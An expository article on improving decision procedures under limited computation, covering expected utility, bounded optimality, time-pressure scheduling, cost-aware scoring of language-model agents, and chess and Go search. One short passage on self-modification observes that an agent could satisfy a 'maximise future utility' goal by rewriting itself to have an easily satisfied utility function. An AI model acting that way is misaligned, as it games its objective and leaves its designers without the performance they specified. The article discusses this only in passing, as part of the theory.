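# Improving a decision procedure under limited computation

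## What a decision procedure is and what counts as improving one

A decision procedure is a program or method that maps the information an agent has to an action, using some amount of time and memory. The agent can be a person, a company or a machine. A chess program, for example, takes in a position and returns a move. Two procedures for the same task can differ in the quality of their actions and in the time and memory they use to find them. A procedure that computes for longer usually finds better actions, but this often leaves less time to act. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study this trade-off under the name "bounded rationality", a term that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

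### Expected utility

Actions are usually compared by their expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. This result depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead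 of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would rank the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

Icard (2023) notes in *Resource Rationality* that the utilities in the sum need not be the agent's own, since an engineer may stipulate them to get a machine to do a task.

### The principle and the procedure

The rule "choose the act with the highest expected utility" ranks acts but leaves open how to find the highest-ranked one. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a way to assess what decision procedures produce, not as a procedure itself. A walker who packs an umbrella every November out of habit satisfies the rule whenever packing it has the highest expected utility, even if the walker never calculates this.

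Calculating can leave the walker worse off. Suppose that the walker cannot tell which act is better without calculating, and that the delay reduces utility by *c*. Calculating and then taking the umbrella is worth 5 − *c*, while tossing a coin is worth 4.5, the average of 5 and 4. Calculating is therefore better than tossing a coin only if *c* is below 0.5. If *c* is above 1, a walker who calculates and gets the right answer does worse than one who leaves the umbrella at home without calculating. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a general version of this as an exercise. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which is better and then do that. The third option also ends in a left or right turn but loses some utility to the deliberation, so turning one way immediately generally has higher expected utility, though the agent doesn't know which way.

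The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty in 1967 about the theory he had done much to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the bettor already knows, so complying fully with the theory means computing it, even if that costs more than the prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar case with a time limit, in which someone is offered £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The best act is to say "181 and 457", but hardly anyone could find that answer in time.

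*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) named the two ideas separately. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon saw no point in prescribing a best solution that no procedure can find with an acceptable amount of computing. One example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. A computer could in principle compare every route, but as cities are added there are soon too many routes for any machine to check, so the salesman needs an efficient way to find a good one.

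Expected utility is still useful as a principle because it defines what a good result is. Peano's axioms similarly define what counts as a correct sum, though no teacher would give them to a child who is bad at addition. Finding the procedure that gets closest to a good result with an acceptable amount of computation requires a separate inquiry.

### Four standards of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes four properties that a designer might aim for, which set different standards for how close to ideal a procedure should be. A chess program with three minutes for its next move shows how they differ.

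Perfect rationality means acting at every instant so as to maximise expected utility given the available information. A perfectly rational chess player would make the best move the instant it saw the position. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, imagined two such players surveying the pieces before the first move, after which either one resigns or they agree to a draw. One of those outcomes must be correct, because chess is finite and hides nothing from either side, but nobody has established which. The Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, a column on the 2026 world championship match, still describes the game as unsolved, although the vast majority of games between engines end in draws. Because selecting an action takes computation, and therefore time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any non-trivial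 environment.

Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed and requires only that a program eventually return the move that was right when it started. A program could do this by following every line of play to the end of the game, though Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They describe an agent by what it does at each moment, including doing nothing while it computes, so in a three-minute game this program makes no move and loses on time. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, identify the weakness that the standard requires a machine to be able to compute the answer but does not limit how much computation it uses.

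In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". This involves two levels of computation. Object-level computations work out what to do in the world, in chess by examining continuations of the game, and metalevel computations work out which object-level computations to run. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a Type II chess program runs the set of computations that leads to the best move, out of all the sets that finish within three minutes.

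This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the metalevel takes time too, and choosing the ideal three minutes of analysis can be harder than the chess problem itself. Russell and Subramanian suspect that a program that always chose ideally would mostly play the same moves as a perfect player. Most of the difficulty would then lie in the choosing, which the standard treats as taking no time. Good did propose a simple and nearly practical metalevel rule for chess, but Russell and Subramanian judge it far from optimal. They see no way to justify settling for such a rule as long as the standard covers one decision at a time, though they allow that Good may have meant something broader.

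Bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's proposal, compares whole programs. The bounded-optimal chess program is the one with the highest expected utility, over the games it will face, among all the programs that the given computer can run. It may waste half a minute on an obvious recapture or misplay certain endgames, as long as no other program that the computer can run does better overall. They argue for judging programs because designers control programs, and because only a standard for programs avoids demands that no program could meet.

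Critics have an objection to any standard of this kind: finding the best program is itself a computation, often as hard as the original task, so the problem reappears one level up. Icard replies that the assessment can come from outside. A designer scores the programs, and the program has no duty to score itself while it runs. For this purpose Icard writes the value of a program π as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

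where U is how well the program performs its task and C is what its computation costs, in the same units. A change to a procedure is then an improvement if it raises V. Suppose that a new way of judging positions adds 3 units of performance to a chess program and 5 units of computing cost. On that machine the change does harm. On a machine that runs the same code five times more cheaply the added cost is 1, and the identical change is worth making. If there is a hard deadline in place of a running cost, the comparison is simply of performance among the programs that finish in time.

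### Search trees and minimax

Many procedures choose an action by looking ahead. The action sequences that a procedure examines are usually drawn as a search tree, which branches out from the present situation. Each situation is a node, the present one is the root, and the nodes where the procedure stops looking ahead are the leaves.

Charikar and Sadigh (2019) use a small game in a Stanford course. One player picks bin A, B or C. The opponent then picks one of the two numbers in that bin, and the first player wants that number to be as large as possible. The game tree has a root, three nodes below it and six leaves.

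| First player's choice | Numbers in the bin | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50, 50 | −50 | 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −5, 15 | −5 | 5 |

Minimax works backwards through such a tree, assuming that each player makes the choice that is best for them. The opponent wants a small number, so bin A is worth −50 to the first player, bin B is worth 1 and bin C is worth −5. The first player therefore picks B. If the opponent instead picked numbers at random, C would be the better choice, with an expected value of 5. Minimax is equivalent to maximising expected utility when a player is certain of facing a perfect adversary.

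Here every leaf is the end of the game, so its value is a matter of fact. The same is true of small games such as Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time. *Adversarial Search* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) shows the whole tree for two piles of two matches, where whoever takes the last match loses. Working back from the leaves shows that the second player can always win, because they can answer any first move by leaving exactly one match.

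Chess programs have to stop searching well before the end of the game, so they need an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is. Shannon's adds up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), makes small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement, and subtracts the opponent's total. Shannon then works through a tree with three moves for White and three replies to each. After Black's best replies, the three moves score +1, −7 and −6 for White, so White plays the first. The arithmetic is the same as with the bins, but the numbers at the leaves are now guesses, and they can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. A program that stops searching just after White has captured a queen counts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to take a queen back.

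The size of a tree depends on its branching factor, *b*, which is the number of options at each step, and its depth, *d*, which is the number of steps looked ahead. In a game, one step is a single move by one player, which programmers call a ply. Some courses count differently. In Stanford's *Evaluation functions*, a depth of one means that every player has moved once. The first step from the root leads to *b* nodes, each with *b* successors, so there are *b* × *b* nodes at the second step and *b*ᵈ leaves after *d* steps. Shannon's example has 3² = 9 leaves. With a branching factor of 35, a common estimate for chess, the leaves make up about 97 per cent of all the nodes, so the last step takes far more computation than all the earlier ones together.

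The formula is approximate, because real games do not offer the same number of options at every turn. Lecture slides from UC Irvine put noughts and crosses at about five options a turn for nine turns, or 5⁹ = 1,953,125 leaves. Counting one square fewer at each turn gives at most 9! = 362,880 sequences. A computer can deal with either number. For chess the slides give 35¹⁰⁰, which is around 10¹⁵⁴. Shannon, assuming about 30 options a turn and a game of 40 moves by each side, arrived at 10¹²⁰ lines of play, and reckoned that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. (The division actually comes to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

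### Ways of improving a procedure

The simplest improvement is to search a deeper tree with the same method. Each extra ply multiplies the work by the branching factor *b*, so when *b* is 35, doubling the computer's speed adds only about a fifth of a ply in the same time.

A procedure can also improve by concentrating its search on the branches that might change the decision. Strong human chess players depend on this. Simon, drawing on Adriaan de Groot's work and later studies, reports that an expert seldom considers as many as 100 branches before moving. Choosing branches well requires some estimate of the value of further computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computation used.

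Experts can search so little partly because they remember many patterns and what to do about them. Learning from search works similarly, since earlier searches produce better evaluations or better guesses about which moves to examine. Nim is the extreme case, where a short calculation on the sizes of the piles, written in binary, determines exactly who is winning. As Shannon points out, a machine with an exact evaluation function can play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

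The last way is to rewrite the procedure, replacing its search method, its evaluation function or the whole program. A human engineer may do this, or the agent may do it to itself, which is called self-modification. A rewrite can make improvements that no setting of the old program allows. It can also introduce new errors, so whoever accepts it needs evidence that the new version is better, either a proof or test results.

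Once an agent can change itself, the instruction to "maximise future utility" becomes ambiguous. It may mean accepting a loss now for larger gains later, both measured by the agent's present utility function. It may also mean serving whatever utility function the future agent has, which an agent could do with very little effort by giving itself one that is easy to satisfy.

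## Scoring a whole procedure on a given machine

Improving a decision procedure first requires choosing a measure of "better". The measure has to account for how good the procedure's actions are, when it takes them, and how often each kind of situation comes up. Russell and Subramanian define such a score precisely enough to calculate.

### Programs, machines and environments

V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the score of a program *l* running on a machine *M* in an environment *E*. At each time step, the machine takes in what the agent perceives, updates the program's memory and outputs an action, which may be "do nothing" if the calculation is unfinished. The actions drive the environment through a series of states, and the score is the number that a utility function assigns to the whole series. The designer chooses the utility function, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

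Most programs have to work in more than one environment. A chess program, for example, meets many opponents. The designer therefore gives each environment in a set **E** a probability p(*E*) and takes the average:

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ p(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*).

The bounded-optimal program is the one that maximises this average over L_M, the set of all programs that the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), for *l* in L_M.

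Unlike Icard's V = U − C, this formula needs no separate penalty for computation, because the utility function already counts a game lost on time as a loss.

Limiting the choice to L_M keeps the standard achievable. Perfect rationality maximises over every mapping from perceptions to actions, including mappings that no program on the machine could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian call a mapping feasible if some program on *M* produces the right action at the right moment, which is much stricter than being computable, since computability only requires the right output eventually. L_M always contains a best program, because a machine with finite memory has a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes has 2^67,108,864 of them. Few of these play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian don't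 identify it.

### Three kinds of time pressure

To prove results about l_opt, Russell and Subramanian simplify the task. It is divided into episodes that each start afresh and end with an action. The program runs ready-made rules in a fixed order. A rule takes *t* seconds to run and recommends an action with expected quality *q*. When the time or the rules run out, the program takes the action recommended by the best rule that has finished. The best program depends on how delay affects utility.

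If the deadline is fixed and known, finishing early earns nothing extra, and the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time.

**Fixed loss per unit of time.** If each second loses a fixed amount *c*, as when a taxi waits with its meter running, the best program is the single rule with the highest *q* − *ct*. The textbook section *Computational Limits*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, applies the same subtraction to an algorithm whose answer keeps improving. In its example, the agent should act after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its initial guess. A constant rate of loss is only an approximation, since nobody can keep losing utility at the same rate forever.

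**Random deadline.** If the program doesn't know how long it has, it may do better by running several rules, starting with a quick one so that it has an answer if the deadline comes early. Russell and Subramanian assume that the program gets a signal when the deadline arrives and can answer at once. They leave aside the harder case without a signal, as when a researcher keeps polishing a paper while a rival may publish first.

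The case of a random deadline is easiest to follow with a performance profile, a graph of the quality of the action the program would return if interrupted at time *t*. For a sequence of rules, the profile is a staircase. It stays at zero until the first rule finishes and rises whenever a better rule finishes. It never falls, because the program keeps its best answer. The program's value is the average height of the staircase, weighted by the probability of the deadline falling at each moment. If all moments in a range are equally likely, the value is proportional to the area under the staircase over that range.

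### A worked example

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three rules, whose quality and run time in seconds are (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7). The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

Suppose that the program runs all three in order. The first rule finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would need until 14 seconds, so it never finishes. The deadline has a 0.2 chance of arriving before there is any answer, a 0.5 chance of arriving when only the first rule has finished, and a 0.3 chance of arriving after the second has finished. The sequence is therefore worth

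0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No other sequence of these rules does better, though the second rule alone does equally well (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Running the first rule beforehand provides an answer during the 5 seconds that the second rule takes, but delays the second rule's answer by 2 seconds. With this kind of deadline, if both rules can finish, a quick rule is worth running first only if it delivers more quality per second than the rule it delays. All three rules deliver 0.1 per second, so the gain and the loss cancel.

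Suppose an engineer can make one improvement to the third rule. Cutting its run time from 7 seconds to 4 would let it finish before 60 per cent of deadlines, so the rule run alone would be worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Raising its quality from 0.7 to a perfect 1.0, still at 7 seconds, would make it worth only 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30, because it would miss 70 per cent of deadlines.

Under other kinds of time pressure, the other investment can be better. This table gives the value of the best program the engineer could build from the three rules in each case.

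| Time pressure | Original rules | Third rule cut to 4 seconds | Third rule raised to quality 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deadline, 0 to 10 seconds | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Fixed deadline at 5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fixed deadline at 8 seconds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Cost of 0.05 per second | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A rule's value also depends on the machine. A computer twice as fast would run the original third rule in 3.5 seconds, so with a random deadline the rule would be worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. That is slightly more than the engineer gets by speeding up the rule on the old computer.

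### The mail sorter

A mail-sorting machine scans the address on a letter, reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, which happens at a random time. Russell and Subramanian started from a real design that used a single neural network to read the postcodes, and simulated using a sequence of networks instead.

Their simulation had 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59 per cent at one second and 99.5 per cent at six. A correct delivery scored 1, a misdelivery scored 0, and the program could also send a letter to a reject bin. They compared four policies:

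- the optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- a network chosen to finish in 50 per cent of cases
- a network chosen to finish in 90 per cent of cases.

Under the three single-network policies, the machine rejected a letter if the network had not finished in time.

The sorter achieved the most utility per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate the optimal sequence beat the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware, mainly because it rejected fewer letters. The 50 per cent policy kept up with the best single network only when letters arrived at least every two seconds, and the 90 per cent policy did badly when they arrived at least every three seconds. In a second simulation, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and varied how regular the gaps were. The sequence's lead grew as the gaps became less regular,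 while its own performance hardly changed.

The 7 per cent depends on an assumed accuracy curve, not a measured one. The more general result, that a quick fallback is worth more when deadlines are less predictable, has since appeared in work with language models. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested agents on three games that continued while the agents reasoned. Agents that reacted quickly made worse decisions, and agents that planned at length did poorly when time was short. AgileThinker, a system that combined the two approaches, performed well in both respects.

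### When the environment is uncertain

These calculations assume that the rules' qualities, the run times and the distribution of deadlines are known. In practice a designer rarely knows the distribution over environments, which is an obvious objection to the approach.

Part of the answer is to learn the missing numbers. Russell and Subramanian consider a learning algorithm that uses training episodes to find a good rule for each run time and to estimate its quality. Suppose that every learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with that run time, and every quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth. The program built from these rules then satisfies

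V(l_opt) − V(*l*) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

Using slightly worse rules adds at most ε to the loss. Errors in the estimates add at most 2ε_q, because they can make the best sequence look ε_q worse than it is and a poor sequence look ε_q better. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04. This bound holds with probability greater than 1 − *m*(δ + δ_q), where *m* is the number of rules in the optimal program, δ is the chance that a learned rule falls outside its error margin, and δ_q is the chance that an estimate does.

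The theorem still assumes that the designer knows the run times and the deadlines, and that future episodes come from the same distribution as the training episodes. Russell and Subramanian call this last assumption too restrictive, partly because what an agent learns may change the situations it meets next.

Often, though, the designer does not need the whole distribution. In the example above, suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to some latest time. The perfect 7-second rule is then better than the 4-second rule only if that latest time is more than 14 seconds away. A designer who is sure it is less than 14 seconds away can choose the 4-second rule without knowing the latest time more precisely.

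Another answer is to look for a design that works under any time pressure, using a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists compare sorting methods by how fast the work grows as the list gets longer, ignoring constant factors such as one method being twice as fast on every list. Similarly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. Such a program needs at most a faster computer to match the others, but this means little if *k* is enormous, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge.

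They use this standard to build what they call a universal program. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival program answers at time *t*. The first deadline at or after *t* is less than 2*t*, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. On a machine four times faster, the universal program will therefore have an equally good answer by time *t*, whatever *t* is.

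With the three rules above, the universal program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the first rule for the 2- and 4-second deadlines, and the third rule for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, while the best sequence on the original machine takes 7 seconds to reach 0.5. But on the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16, and a program built for that deadline is worth 0.25. The universal program also needs a stopping condition, either a signal at the deadline or a target quality that the designer supplies.

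Theorists have also proposed a distribution that would cover every case. AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and weights an environment program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy ignores the agent's own computation. AIXI supplies the probabilities p(*E*) but leaves out the machine, so it does not help to choose between a fast program and a slow one.

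### When the best program is hard to find

When the set of rules is fixed, finding the best program is not as hard as the original task. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, sequences to consider for the mail sorter's 40 networks. Their method builds the best sequence from shorter ones in a number of steps proportional to *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of rules and *L* is their total run time. For the mail sorter, this is about 1.3 million steps, which a computer can do in moments.

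The objection is much stronger for larger sets of programs. Automated machine learning, in which software searches for the best learning program for a set of data, is a practical example. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that the software has to train and test each candidate to judge it. Developers therefore set time limits and use shortcuts, such as starting with candidates that did well on earlier data sets. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools divide their time in a provably optimal way.

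Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably unachievable for larger sets of programs, which is one reason they propose the looser standard. But the difficulty is in finding the maximum of V. Someone choosing between a current program and a proposed replacement only needs to know which has the higher V. How much computation to spend looking for replacements and how many trials to run to tell two scores apart are separate decisions.

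### Scoring AI agents net of cost

Such scores now matter in practice because users can pay for more or less reasoning from the same language model. Models write out their reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token costs money and takes time to generate.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything into dollars. The cost of a query is

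C + λ_L × L + λ_E × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right),

where C is the price of the computation, L is the delay in seconds, λ_L is what a second of delay costs the user and λ_E is what a mistake costs. The best system has the lowest average cost. This is the fixed-cost case again, with a price on errors. Suppose that one model costs 1 cent a query and gets 20 per cent wrong, while another costs 10 cents and gets 5 per cent wrong. The dearer model costs 9 cents more and avoids 0.15 mistakes per query, so it is worth using if a mistake costs more than 60 cents.

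Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on hard mathematics questions. The models that reasoned at length cost 10 to 100 times more per question, but when delay cost nothing, they were the better choice if a mistake cost more than $0.20. (The paper's abstract gives this threshold as $0.01.) When delay cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to about $100. Zellinger and Thomson recommend that businesses automating skilled work usually choose the most powerful model, because mistakes in such work cost far more than computing.

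This advice depends on the price of a mistake, which is hard to set. Zellinger and Thomson derive a price of $333 for a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts. That is roughly what an error costs the doctor, and a patient would presumably set a higher price. If the price is uncertain, they suggest finding the best model for each price in a range, since the same model is often best across much of the range.

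*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler score, the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer, and compares it with the cost of hiring a human expert. A model that costs 10 cents a try and is right half the time would score 20 cents. Zellinger and Thomson object that this score treats repeated tries as independent, although a model that fails a question once may well fail it again.

Other researchers report cost and accuracy side by side and let the user decide how to weigh them. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They scored each model together with its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around it), and so evaluated whole programs. The scaffold made a large difference. On one set of web-browsing tasks, two combinations of model and scaffold had accuracies only two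 percentage points apart, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. The most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of the nine sets.

Prices also change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model had fallen by 80 per cent since its release, so a comparison in dollars needs regular updating. Counting tokens avoids this problem but can produce a different ranking.

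When systems are equally accurate, cost can still distinguish them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that two agents both scored 97.4 per cent on a test of reproducing scientific results, but one cost roughly 60 per cent less than the other. Few papers provide the figures for such a comparison. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks found that they disclosed essentially nothing about the cost of running the models.

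*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of time most clearly. It tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction, under different clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the task paused while they reasoned, but 14 and 24 per cent respectively when it continued in real time. The paused test in effect measures calculative rationality, while the real-time test measures the program on its machine. In one real-time game of Gomoku, a board game, a model's reasoning mentioned the ten-second limit for a move, but the model kept rechecking the coordinates and took 12.5 seconds.

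A third clock advanced by one second for every 64 tokens, so a model's score did not depend on how fast the company's computers ran it. Models built for live conversation ranked fairly well in real time, but below all four ordinary models on the token clock. Their real-time ranking may therefore have been due in large part to the fast hardware and software that ran them.

More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. On the token clock, it raised Kimi-K3's success rate from 24 to 36 per cent and lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44 to 30 per cent. Each task is worth two percentage points, so changes smaller than these mean little.

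Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning failed to improve the accuracy of 2025 models in 21 of 36 comparisons, even with no penalty for delay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark on which giving agents more tools and evidence could lower their accuracy. This cannot happen in Russell and Subramanian's model, because the program is given the quality of each rule and keeps the answer from the best one. A language model that revises its answer has no such guarantee, so its performance profile has to be measured.

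One way to score a procedure is to stop the model partway. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at set numbers of tokens, asks for an answer each time and plots the average quality. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts how likely a model is to answer correctly, answer wrongly or not finish within any given token budget. A user can then see whether a larger budget would mostly turn unfinished answers into right ones or wrong ones.

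Developers can also improve a model's performance profile through training. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems, interrupting it at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. They rewarded correct answers at each point, weighted by the probability of having that budget. With equal weights, the total reward approximates the area under the performance profile, which Russell and Subramanian's optimal sequence maximises when the deadline is uniformly distributed.

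The trained models beat a standard training method at every budget. Equal weights gave the best results at small budgets, and the choice of weights made little difference at large ones. This is encouraging for a developer who does not know how long users will wait. But a version that put all the weight on the largest budget also beat the standard method at every budget, so some of the gain came from other changes Qi and colleagues made to the training.

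*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) compares models trained to reason under time pressure with models trained in environments that waited while they reasoned. The two methods that trained under time pressure matched or beat every alternative in all settings. Their agents still did worse as the time pressure increased, and one of the two methods lost 43 per cent of its reward on average at the most extreme setting.

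## Searching a larger tree

Looking further ahead can correct mistakes in the evaluation function. Shannon's program stopped searching just after White captured a queen. Searching one more ply would have revealed Black's recapture and corrected the nine-point error. A deeper search also gets closer to the end of the game, where evaluations are usually more accurate, and reaches more positions whose outcome is certain, such as checkmate.

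Extra depth can also just push an error further away. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describes a program that is bound to lose a knight. If the program gives up a pawn first, the loss of the knight falls just beyond its search depth, so it counts the knight as saved. It faces the same choice on the next move and gives up another pawn, until it has lost several pawns and then the knight. This is called the horizon effect, and people used to exploit it to beat computers.

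### Alpha-beta pruning and iterative deepening

A program can search deeper in the same time if it skips branches that cannot affect its choice. In the game with three bins, the first player picks a bin and the opponent then picks one of its two numbers. Suppose the program examines bin B first and finds that it is worth 1. It then looks at bin A and finds −50. The opponent could pick that number, so A is worth at most −50 and the program can skip A's other number. The −5 in bin C rules out C in the same way. The program chooses B, as full minimax would, after reading four of the six numbers.

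Alpha-beta pruning stops searching a position anywhere in the tree as soon as nothing further there could change the decision. It tracks alpha, the score that the program can already guarantee, and beta, the score that the opponent can already limit it to.

The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program searched the bins in the order A, C, B and read the larger number in each first, it would have to read all six numbers. It saves the most when it always examines the best move first. To show that this move is worth at least *v*, it must examine only one move at each of its own turns, but every reply at each of the opponent's turns. With *b* options at half of the *d* steps, that makes *b*^(*d*/2) leaves. To show that no other move is worth more than *v*, it must examine every move of its own but only one good reply to each, which also makes *b*^(*d*/2) leaves. One leaf belongs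 to both sets, so the total for an even depth is 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1.

With 35 options a turn and a depth of 8, a search with perfect ordering examines about 3 million leaves, compared with 2.25 trillion for full minimax. Perfect ordering therefore lets a program search roughly twice as deep with the same work.

Programs usually find a good move order by iterative deepening. They search to depth one, then start again and search to depth two, and so on, starting each round with the moves that did best in the previous one. The repetition adds little time. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, all the rounds together take about 1.2 times as long as the last. The program also has a move ready whenever its time runs out, as Russell and Subramanian's universal program does.

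The growth in work from one round to the next is the effective branching factor, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In chess, perfect alpha-beta pruning reduces it from about 35 to about the square root of that, or 6. The value of a faster computer follows from this. If doubling the speed buys *x* extra steps, then 2*b*^*d* = *b*^(*d*+*x*), and so

*x* = ln 2 / ln *b*.

With an effective branching factor of 6, *x* is 0.39, about twice as much as without pruning.

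Modern engines do much better than this. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish chess engine's wiki, lists the number of positions that each version visited in a single search from the starting position. Stockfish 17 reached a depth of 50 after about 423 million positions, which means the number grew by an average factor of 1.49 per step. Between depths 40 and 50, it grew tenfold, or by a factor of 1.26 per step, so doubling the speed in that range would add about three steps. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49.

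Alpha-beta pruning alone could not produce such figures. Stockfish also cuts short its analysis of moves that look poor, so a depth of 50 applies only to the lines that look most promising. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of the search, but cutting analysis short in this way can cause Stockfish to miss a good move.

### Gains in playing strength

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

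In one of the older tests in *Useful data*, Stockfish played 1,000 games against a copy of itself that had an eighth of the time, 60 seconds a game plus 0.6 seconds a move. The version with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo points. Eight times as long is three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 73 points on average, or an expected score of 60 per cent.

Doublings were worth more in faster games. With a base of 10 seconds, Stockfish running on eight processor threads beat the single-threaded version by 327 points, but lost by 66 points to a single-threaded version given eight times as long. Adding the two margins gives a rough estimate of 393 points for eight times the time, or 131 per doubling. This suggests that the gain from a doubling nearly halves when the base time is six times longer, probably because strong players already draw many of their games,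 which leaves less to win. Newer versions of Stockfish also gain less from extra time. In games of about 5 seconds, a 20 per cent difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15.

A program can also use its computation to search more widely. Stockfish normally works out only its best move precisely, but it can be set to do this for its best five. This setting added 64 points when every search went to a depth of 18, but subtracted 235 when the time was fixed instead, because it left less time for depth. A test at a fixed depth can therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement.

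Search also uses memory. Stockfish stores positions it has already examined so that it does not have to search them again. In games of 240 seconds, cutting this store from 256 megabytes to 1 megabyte weakened Stockfish by 95 points.

These gains are useful for judging other improvements. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to match Stockfish 17 in 10-second games, and about 16 times as long in 60-second games. The changes made over those three versions were therefore equivalent to roughly three or four doublings of speed.

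### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search depends heavily on its evaluation function. In Go, programmers long struggled to write a good one, and they had more success with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time and judges moves by averages. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks. In the version that Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe, the program repeats three steps:

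1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not visited before, or the end of the game.
2. **Evaluation.** It adds the new position to the tree and estimates its value. It can do this by playing random moves to the end of the game, or by using a handwritten evaluation function or a neural network.
3. **Backpropagation.** It updates the average value and the number of visits for every position on the path it followed.

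When the time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

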